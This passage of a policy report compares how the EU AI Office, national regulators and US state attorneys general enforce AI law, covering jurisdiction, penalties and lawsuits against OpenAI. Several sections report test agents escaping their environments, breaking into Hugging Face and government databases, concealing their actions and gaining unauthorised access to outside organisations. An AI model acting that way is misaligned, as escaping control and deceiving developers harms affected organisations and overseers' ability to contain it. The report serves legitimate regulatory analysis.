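South Korea's communications standards body has suggested that the network could one day lead joint investigations. Grok would have been a good case for one. Regulators in ten countries could have given Grok the same prompts on the same day and compared the results to see where X's local restrictions worked and whether a user could get around them from abroad. Each regulator could then have applied its own law to the shared evidence, much as the four Canadian privacy offices did with ChatGPT.

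## How the AI Act divides cases between national authorities and the Commission

While regulators applied older laws to Grok, EU lawmakers were revising the AI Act, which had entered into force in August 2024 with its rules starting in stages. The European Parliament approved a set of amendments on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, six days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

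Under the AI Act, whether a case goes to the Commission or to a national authority depends on what the product is and who built it. The Act has no lead authority, so a company can't get a different regulator for its chatbot by opening its European headquarters in Dublin instead of Madrid.

### Models and the systems built on them

The Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained network itself, and a system is a product that somebody builds with it, such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting job applications. The AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models. Under the amended Article 75, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it also has exclusive competence over two groups of systems:

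- systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own provider, or by another company in the same corporate group
- systems that are one of the largest platforms or search engines under the DSA, or that are built into one

The amendments added the mention of corporate groups. Before that, the Office had power over a system only if the same provider had developed both the system and the model. A company might have avoided the Office's oversight by putting the two in separate subsidiaries.

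National market surveillance authorities supervise nearly all other AI systems. They also supervise some systems that the model's provider built itself, including those in medical devices and other products with their own EU safety laws, and those used to help run critical infrastructure or assist judges. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the main reason is that specialised supervisors already cover these sectors.

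A country therefore usually needs several authorities. For example, its financial supervisor checks a bank's credit-scoring system, while its data protection authority or a similarly independent body checks the facial recognition that police use.

### One model in three products

Suppose a Californian developer offers Europeans a chatbot based on its own language model. A Dutch software firm uses the same model in a tool that ranks job applicants, and a German manufacturer puts it in a medical device that suggests diagnoses.

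| Product | Who supervises the model | Who supervises the product | Start of high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own chatbot | AI Office | AI Office | Usually none apply |
| The Dutch firm's hiring tool | AI Office | National market surveillance authorities | 2 December 2027 |
| The German firm's medical device | AI Office | Normally the national authorities for medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

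If the hiring tool ranks women too low, the Dutch authority can order the software firm to fix or withdraw it. The authority can't order the Californian developer to change the model, even if the model is the cause. It may also struggle to find the cause, because the software firm knows little about how the developer trained the model. The authority can then ask the AI Office to get the missing information, and the Office has 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant.

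National authorities supervise the employers in their own countries that use the hiring tool. They also supervise any employer that pastes applications into the chatbot and asks it to pick the best ones, although the AI Office supervises the chatbot's provider.

The AI Office would supervise the hiring tool if the Californian developer had built it or bought the Dutch firm, because hiring is not one of the areas reserved for national authorities. The medical device would stay with the national authorities whoever made it. Few companies would arrange a takeover to change regulators, but Articles 75 to 75d contain no rule for a national case that is still open when the tool changes owners. The GDPR also lacks a rule on a similar point, which led to the dispute over Italy's fine against OpenAI.

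### How one country's ban can spread

Articles 79 to 81 set out what a national authority does about a risky system under its supervision.

1. If the authority has good reason to think that a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it evaluates whether the system complies with the Act.
2. If the system doesn't comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. The company has to make any correction throughout the EU.
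3. If the company fails to do so, the authority bans or restricts the system in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other countries.
4. The other authorities and the Commission have three months to object. If none of them does, the law treats the ban as justified, and the other countries must take suitable measures against the system too.
5. If anyone objects, the Commission decides whether the ban was justified, within six months of the notification. If it was, every country must restrict the system. If it wasn't, the first country must lift its ban.

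For example, on 1 March 2028 the Portuguese authority might order a firm to correct its hiring tool. The firm has until 22 March to comply. If it does nothing, Portugal can ban the tool the next day, and the other countries have until late June to object. If Germany objects, the Commission must rule by late September. The ban applies in the meantime. The initial evaluation has no deadline, however, and many data protection cases have spent years at that stage.

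A company can also declare that a system used in a sensitive area, such as hiring, is not high-risk. Under Article 80, the national authority can check this claim and order the company to meet the duties for high-risk systems. It can fine a company that misclassified its system to avoid those duties.

This procedure favours the authority that acts first much more than the GDPR does. Unlike Hamburg's three-month ban on WhatsApp data sharing, a national ban under the AI Act has no fixed end date, and it spreads to other member states if nobody objects. Disagreements go to the Commission, which has a deadline, rather than to a board of national authorities as under the GDPR. That should be quicker, but it lets the Commission decide cases that are formally national.

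None of this applies to systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence. A national authority that suspects a breach by ChatGPT's provider can only send the Office a reasoned request. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. If it refuses, it must give reasons, but the national authority can't act in its place under Articles 75 to 75d. Under the GDPR, by contrast, Norway could rely on a presumption of urgency once Ireland had left Norway's formal request unanswered for a month.

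### Missing authorities and postponed duties

The procedure only works in countries that have an authority to use it. In March 2026, the Commission listed a single point of contact for only eight of the 27 member states. National authorities must also go through their country's contact point to send requests to the AI Office about cases that belong to the Office.

More countries have probably designated their authorities since March, but the Commission gave no new count when enforcement began. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) notes only that effective enforcement will depend on countries designating their authorities properly and giving them enough resources. Even a full list would not show how many authorities are ready, because a country can name an authority long before it hires anyone who can examine an AI system.

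The lawmakers said they postponed the duties on high-risk systems partly because national authorities were set up late and technical standards were delayed. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products such as medical devices.

Until the Act's high-risk rules apply, national authorities can enforce only a small part of it. They can act against banned practices and against chatbots that don't tell users they are talking to a machine. The maker of a hiring tool doesn't yet breach the Act's high-risk rules by failing to test it for bias, though existing anti-discrimination and data protection law still applies.

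The delay gives governments time to hire and train inspectors, but it also removes much of the pressure to do so, since the budget of an authority with few rules to enforce is easy to cut. Companies have a reason to release systems before the deadline. A system already on the market before its deadline has to meet the new duties only if its maker substantially modifies it later, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A firm could put its hiring tool on sale in November 2027 and leave it largely unchanged for years. Makers that regularly switch to newer models may lose this exemption quickly.

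### The ban on AI tools that make intimate images

The amendments also gave national authorities a new ban to enforce. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A provider breaks the ban if it offers a system intended for making such material. It also breaks the ban if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and the provider has no adequate safeguards, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its output. The safeguards don't have to be perfect, but they must match the state of the art and account for users who try to get around them. The provider must also respond to reports of misuse.

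A business or public body breaks the ban only if it uses an AI system for this purpose. The Act doesn't cover purely personal use, so authorities have to rely on criminal law to deal with someone who makes such images privately at home.

The ban covers exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity. It doesn't cover partly nude images that show neither, so it would not apply to many of the underwear and swimwear pictures in the most-quoted estimate of Grok's output. Lawmakers limited the ban this way partly to protect freedom of expression and harmless uses, such as trying on clothes virtually.

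The AI Office enforces the ban against chatbots built into the largest platforms. National authorities enforce it against, for example, a small "nudify" app whose maker built it on another company's model. When a national authority enforces the ban, other countries have 30 days to object to its measure instead of the usual three months, and the Commission has 60 days to decide instead of six months. The case against a nudify app should be easy to prove, since its maker advertises what it does. Enforcing the ban may be harder if the maker is anonymous or has no office in Europe, as regulators found with Clearview.

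### ChatGPT as a very large service

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA, which has stricter rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI will have to assess the service's systemic risks every year, reduce them and pay for independent audits. These duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company, so around the end of 2026.

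The designation changes less under the AI Act, where the AI Office was already competent for ChatGPT because OpenAI had built both the chatbot and the model. But the exceptions for areas such as medical devices and critical infrastructure apply only when the Office is competent because of who built the system. Article 75 contains no such exceptions for the largest platforms and search engines. If OpenAI added a function to ChatGPT that counted as a medical device, the AI Office could now claim the case, which would previously have belonged to national authorities.

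According to the amendments' recitals, the designation also means that the assessment of such a system starts with the risk assessment, risk reduction and audit under the DSA. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. The Commission enforces both laws, but it may use information obtained under one to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If OpenAI refused, the Commission would have to ask for the same documents twice. The rule protects companies from having evidence collected for one purpose used against them in another case, but it reduces the benefit of having a single enforcer.

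The GDPR is unaffected, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) remains the lead authority for OpenAI's use of personal data. If ChatGPT makes a false statement about a named politician, the DPC could therefore treat it as inaccurate personal data, and the Commission could treat it as a risk to elections under the DSA.

### What the AI Office can order

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its powers apply wherever a provider has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*), which it has held since 2025. Most providers of the most advanced models have signed a code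 of practice on assessing and reducing systemic risks.

If talks aren't enough, the Office has four main powers over models:

- It can demand documents and other information.
- It can evaluate a model itself, and may ask for access to the source code. It first has to consult a board of national representatives, and it needs a reason: either the documents don't settle whether the provider complies, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk.
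- It can require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw or recall it.
- It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, more than the €1.2 billion Meta was fined over data transfers.

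When it supervises AI systems, the Office can also inspect a company's premises, impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover, and recover the cost of an investigation from a company that broke the rules. None of these powers appear in Articles 88 to 94, which cover the supervision of models. The gap is odd because the Act's rules on cyberattacks and loss of control apply to models. The gap matters less for a company like OpenAI, whose chatbot is a system under the Office's supervision, although an inspector would find little in its European offices if the training and testing took place in California.

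A recall also applies only to the EU market. An order to reduce a risk may protect people outside the EU more than a recall would, if the provider finds it easiest to make one safer model for everyone.

The Office also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the Office a "qualified alert". An alert gives the Office clear grounds to evaluate the model, but the Office doesn't have to act on it. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, last updated on 5 November, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models. The page mentions no alert.

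### The first requests for information

The Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission had contacted more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, later said the questions concerned the security of models, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor their use.

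The letters were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, the Act uses this term for a request that a company may decline to answer, though any answer it gives must be correct. Article 91, however, requires providers of models to supply what the Commission asks for. Stan adds that the Commission can fine a provider just for refusing.

The best-known cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic reported that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission was discussing cybersecurity with both companies by 1 August, the day before its powers began, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

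Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisation in the EU. Accounts differ on when the requests were sent. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates them to October, but the August requests had also gone to providers of the most advanced models, so the two companies may have received more than one.

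Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only asked for information and was still assessing the replies. By then the Commission had known about the incidents for four months. That pace is quick compared with most data protection cases, but slow for companies that release several models a year. California had already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

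### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

Both incidents happened during testing, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Lawyers have therefore questioned whether the Commission can pursue OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents this as the main legal question in the two cases.

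The lawyers rely on the Act's plain wording. Most of its duties fall on a provider, defined as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, so a model that has never left the company has no provider. The exemption is also sensible because developers need to test a model for dangerous behaviour before release without first meeting every rule for finished products.

The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing that a developer deliberately does outside the laboratory to gather data on how a system performs in its intended use. A test in which an agent escapes its test environment and attacks a real company hardly fits that definition, so the Commission would have a weak argument if it claimed that the attack ended the exemption.

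The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which covers the most advanced models. It requires their providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may arise from a model's development, as well as its sale and use. Providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model. These duties would make little sense if the Act did not cover anything that happens before release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which suggests that the Commission is considering this approach.

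The exemption and Article 55 may be compatible. The Commission might lack the power to regulate a test itself but still be able to ask whether a company that sells advanced models in Europe had properly assessed the risks of developing them. If OpenAI or Anthropic later released the tested model in the EU, the Commission could examine how the company had contained it during development. The exemption covers only the period before release, so it would not apply if either company had been testing a model already on sale.

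The dates could cause a separate dispute. The incidents came to light in July 2026, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. The companies might argue that the Commission can't punish them for conduct before 2 August. The Commission could answer that the duties applied throughout and only its enforcement powers were new, or it could focus on what the companies failed to fix afterwards.

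Even under the interpretation based on Article 55, the Commission has much less to rely on if a company never puts its strongest model on the market and uses it only for its own research. Recital 97 of the original Act excludes models used for purely internal processes if those processes are not essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. The Commission could argue that a model which writes the code for a company's public products is essential to them, or that a break-in at another organisation affects people's rights. No court has considered either argument, and until one does, the Act's coverage of internal models will depend largely on how broadly the Commission is willing to interpret it.

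An AI agent can do harm before anyone releases it. If the Commission has to wait for a model to go on sale, it can't prevent an escape during testing. It can only encourage companies to be careful by threatening to examine their conduct later.

### One regulator instead of 27

Central enforcement solves several problems that the GDPR cases exposed. A company can't choose which national regulator oversees its models, and opening a European subsidiary doesn't move a case about a model to another authority. Companies also get one set of questions about each model instead of 27.

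Central enforcement also gives the regulator better incentives. Ireland pays for GDPR investigations that mostly benefit people in other countries. The AI Office works for the whole EU, and the EU budget covers its costs and receives the fines, so no single country has to choose between protecting other Europeans and staying on good terms with a large employer.

The biggest practical weakness is staffing. Before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office had 40 people working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Office sent its August requests to more than 30 companies, so it had little more than one safety employee per company. The think tank Pour Demain found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's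 *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. That is four times the 40 safety staff, if they are the right group to compare.

The July amendments made the shortage worse by adding many chatbots and the largest platforms' AI features to the Office's work. Lawmakers wrote in a recital that the Commission should give the Office enough permanent experts to do its job within a reasonable time. But the recital doesn't create any posts, and it expressly leaves the EU's budget negotiations unaffected.

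The Office is also less independent than a data protection authority. The GDPR requires data protection authorities to be free from outside influence, whereas the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade agreements for the EU. Most of the leading model developers are American, so a decision to restrict one of their models could become an issue in tariff talks. Trade tensions reportedly delayed the DSA case about Grok. There is no comparable report about the AI Office, but its first formal cases would be against two of the most prominent American AI companies. If those cases were delayed, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the cause was careful legal work or politics.

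If the AI Office doesn't act on a model, no other authority can enforce the AI Act against it. National authorities can ask the Office to use its powers, the scientific panel can send an alert, and employees can report breaches through a confidential channel, but the Office decides whether to act. Authorities can still use other laws, as they did with Grok, but the GDPR covers few of the dangers that the rules on advanced models address.

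Central enforcement is still the better choice for models, because national bans do little against a model that attackers can use from abroad. The case is weaker for chatbots and other systems, where a national authority may notice harm first. Lawmakers could let that authority impose a temporary measure at home if the AI Office missed its four-month deadline. They could also require the Office to publish its reasons for not following up an alert from the scientific panel, so that people outside the Commission could judge them.

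## How US states enforce without a lead authority

In the United States, a state attorney general can sue an AI company without asking any other state. Attorneys general, who are elected in most states, are their states' chief lawyers and enforce state consumer protection law on behalf of residents. No rule gives one state the lead, and no board of states settles their disagreements. States often work together, but each decides for itself whether to join. Between June and November 2026, ten states sued OpenAI in ten different state courts.

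### How states build a joint case

A multistate case usually goes like this:

1. One attorney general's office, or a few, starts looking into a company, and others ask to join.
2. The offices agree to share evidence confidentially. Each can still issue its own subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify.
3. A small group of offices runs the investigation and negotiates with the company. It can't commit the others to anything.
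4. If the talks fail, the states sue, either together in one court or separately in their own.
5. If the company offers a settlement, each state decides whether to sign.

The litigation against Meta over teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram followed this pattern. In 2023, 42 attorneys general took part, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial in August 2026, and Meta settled about a week later. *Meta reaches $18B settlement with states*, by Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, reports that Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years in a deal that covers 48 states and needs a court's approval. (News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) counts 47 states, the District of Columbia and some territories.) New Mexico had already gone to trial alone and won.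 Florida stayed out of the settlement because its attorney general thought the terms were too weak.

The settlement gives Florida no rights, but Meta may find it easier to give Florida's teenagers the same protections anyway. More than nine in ten Americans live in the states that settled. Under-18s in those states will get a default limit of two hours a day, according to ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). To leave out Florida and New Mexico, Meta would have to maintain a second version of its apps and defend it to parents there. OpenAI probably made a similar calculation in 2023 when it offered Italy's objection form to all Europeans.

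A settlement doesn't bind competitors, but Meta pays the states the full amount only if TikTok and YouTube make similar concessions, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims*. This gives the states a financial reason to press both companies, and Meta has already urged them to adopt similar measures.

In Europe, a data protection authority that loses a vote at the EDPB must accept the result. No such vote binds American states, so Florida can seek better terms in court. A company that settles with 48 states therefore still faces legal trouble in the other two.

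### Letters and lawsuits against AI companies

Attorneys general often begin with a joint letter. In August 2025, 48 of them wrote to search engines and payment companies to ask what they were doing to limit deepfake pornography, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta to Companies* (2025). Berlin's data protection authority had similarly approached Apple and Google about DeepSeek. A letter isn't binding, but it shows the company how many states might sue.

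On 3 August 2026, 15 states wrote to OpenAI about its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face. Iowa led the group (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)). The states believed OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). They also told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the attack (MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026)). This demand has some legal weight because courts can punish a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit.

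| Date | States | Action concerning OpenAI | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | California, Delaware | Joint letter | ChatGPT's safety for children and teenagers |
| October 2025 | California, Delaware | Conditions on its restructuring | Charitable assets and safety |
| June 2026 | Florida | Lawsuit | ChatGPT's risks to users and the public |
| August 2026 | 15 states led by Iowa | Joint letter | Hugging Face |
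| October 2026 | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | Eight coordinated lawsuits | Harm to users, and rogue agents |
| November 2026 | California | Lawsuit | Hugging Face and other losses of control |

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, and it sued alone. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes ten claims, a demand for up to $10,000 per violation, and an attempt to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. The Florida Attorney General asked the court to stop the alleged practices "in the State of Florida".

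The eight states that sued on 14 October coordinated their cases but filed them separately. They allege that ChatGPT encourages delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes urges people to hurt themselves or others. They also blame OpenAI for "cyberhacking agents", according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). This coalition is much smaller than the one against Meta, and more partisan, since seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans.

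Some of their demands go far beyond chatbots and would restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)). If a judge in one state granted this request, the order could affect research in California and products used worldwide. A judge in another state might refuse the same request or define alignment differently. Each state's highest court has the final say on its own consumer law, so no court could reconcile the two rulings the way the EDPB resolves disputes between national authorities, and OpenAI would probably have to follow the stricter ruling.

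### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

California and Delaware had a power over OpenAI that other states lacked. State attorneys general oversee how charities use their assets, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit headquartered in San Francisco and registered in Delaware. It therefore needed both states' attorneys general to accept its plan to turn its business into a more conventional company that could raise money from investors.

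The attorneys general used the review to raise the issue of ChatGPT's safety. In September 2025 they met OpenAI's lawyers and then warned the company of "serious concerns" about children and teenagers, according to the Associated Press's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025). They wrote that safe deployment "will be required and enforced by our respective offices", as quoted in *States warn OpenAI of serious concerns* (2025).

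The attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead on 28 October 2025. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had investigated for a year and a half. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025) lists concessions on charitable assets and safety, and a promise that OpenAI would stay in California. The binding agreement requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Under Delaware's published conditions, the committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety questions, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not its investors' returns.

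These conditions affect how OpenAI decides whether to release a model. No data protection authority achieved that in the European cases. But the committee belongs to OpenAI, so the conditions work only if its members are willing to stop a profitable product. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, told Bonta in May 2026 that the deal did not adequately protect the nonprofit mission and asked him to reopen it (Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026)).

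The two states could demand so much only because OpenAI needed their consent. They had no similar opportunity with Google or xAI, which did not start as charities.

### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The plan must cover models that a company uses only internally. Only the attorney general can sue for a breach, and the power to sue doesn't depend on the company's history. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas the AI Act's maximum fines rise with a company's turnover.

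Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The narrow definition includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it would depend largely on whether the agents' concealment counted as this kind of deception.

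New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Its penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York could not have applied it to the events of 2026.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm, OpenAI Group, in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in an environment they could escape from, and missed or ignored signs that they had escaped. OpenAI learned from Hugging Face about an attack by agents days after it happened. Other agents allegedly broke into foreign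 government databases that held health information.

OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). About 700 agents took part in the roughly two-and-a-half-day attack on Hugging Face, which found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

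California relies on two older laws, neither of which mentions AI. The first, its Unfair Competition Law, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI broke this law by promising secure testing and close monitoring but providing neither. The second prohibits public nuisance, which means interfering with a right that a whole community shares, such as when a factory pollutes a town's river. The state argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger anyone whose computer is connected to the internet.

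The claim about broken promises is probably easier to prove, because a court can compare OpenAI's statements with its records. But if the law only punished broken promises, a company could protect itself by promising less. SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety plan. The title of California's complaint does not cite SB 53, but the statute could still become relevant because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an "unlawful" practice.

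The nuisance claim is more ambitious. OpenAI could answer that Hugging Face is one private company, that the attack is over, and that a general fear of future attacks does not interfere with any public right. California can point to the other incidents to show that the danger continues. If the state won, it could demand safer testing even from a developer that had made no promises about safety.

The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the violations, and it seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000. If it counted one violation by each defendant for each of a million misled Californians, the penalty would be $5 billion. OpenAI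 could easily pay the smaller sum, so the orders may matter much more than the money.

California doesn't have to show that OpenAI had released the models, because its laws cover business practices in general and testing a model is part of OpenAI's business. The EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI about the same attack, but the law it enforces may not cover models still in testing.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI also pointed to its published investigations and stronger safeguards. These may weaken the case for new court orders, but they don't answer the claim that OpenAI's earlier statements were misleading.

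The case has barely begun. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a lawsuit, so OpenAI's answer would not be due before mid-December. On 22 November, Bonta repeated in a newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags" (The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)).

### Federal attempts to override state law

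Congress can override state law by passing a statute on a subject within its powers. In 2025 some members proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill (in July, according to the California Attorney General).

On 4 June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a narrower draft proposal that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have to undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the plan within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

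Regular audits would help because attorneys general usually learn of a problem only after something has gone wrong. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate AI development, so they would be obvious candidates for suspension. California's suit against OpenAI is a harder case because it challenges how OpenAI develops its models, but under laws that apply to every business. An override that didn't address such laws would probably lead to years of litigation.

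President Trump tried another route in December 2025 with an executive order. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws it considered too burdensome. EPIC, a privacy group that has contested every such federal move since then, argues that no president or agency can erase a state law (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). EPIC is right about the order. Under the US Constitution, a state law gives way to a valid federal law, which a president can't make alone. An agency can override state law only if Congress has given it that power.

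The order has not stopped states from suing, since all ten suits against OpenAI came after it. But those suits rely largely on general laws, and the order targeted laws written for AI. The order could still discourage a small state that needs the broadband money from passing a new AI law.

A court can also strike down a state law that violates the Constitution. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* described Colorado's AI law as the test case in October 2026. Companies can bring such challenges themselves. In December 2025 xAI sued Bonta over a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data, which xAI considers a trade secret (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). Each win removes one law in one state, so this route is slow and leaves consumer protection law in place.

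As of late October 2026, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Addicting Info. The states therefore keep their powers for now.

### Is a home state a better regulator?

California has much better access to OpenAI than Ireland does, because the people who train and test OpenAI's models work in California and a court there can order them to testify. Ireland's DPC supervises only a subsidiary. California Attorney General Bonta could also speak to Altman directly. In September 2025 he said OpenAI had put "some of their top people in a room with us", according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms in Wake of Suit* (2025).

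Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September 2026, and the state complains that OpenAI answered it with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. California sued 47 days later. Now that the case is in court, a judge can force OpenAI to produce documents.

California also has a stronger incentive to investigate than Ireland does. Nearly 12% of Americans live in California, while a far smaller share of the EU's population lives in Ireland. If an investigation cost $6 million and was worth $1 to each resident, California's 39 million people would gain $39 million. Unlike Ireland, California would find the investigation worthwhile even if it counted only the benefit to its own residents.

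Still, California has more to lose than Ireland if an AI company leaves, because it has the headquarters and many of the best-paid jobs. OpenAI's promise to remain in California is the clearest evidence that local economic interests were part of the negotiations. A state that bargains for both jobs and safety may accept less safety to get the jobs, and EyesOnOpenAI's criticism is consistent with that concern. But nobody has shown that California did this, and the state sued OpenAI about a year later. The promise may even have made the suit easier, since OpenAI can't credibly threaten to leave without breaking it.

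California's record on chatbots is weaker. In 2025 it addressed ChatGPT's risks to teenagers through letters and talks, much as the DPC negotiates with companies. Florida and the eight other states went to court in 2026, but California did not join them. Those states may have found it easier to sue because OpenAI is based elsewhere, though party politics could also explain the difference.

A lenient home state matters less in the US than under the GDPR, because California can't take a case away from Iowa. Iowa would have more trouble getting evidence, but it could collect on a judgment more easily than the Greek authority could collect from Clearview AI. American courts generally have to honour other states' final judgments, with an old exception for some penalties.

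A company also gains less by moving during a case than OpenAI did by opening its Irish subsidiary. If OpenAI moved its headquarters to Texas, the San Francisco court would keep jurisdiction over California's suit.

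## How long cases take and whether penalties survive

California sued OpenAI about four months after the break-in at Hugging Face. The best evidence on how long regulators take to finish a case, rather than start one, comes from cross-border cases under the GDPR.

### Eight months or three years

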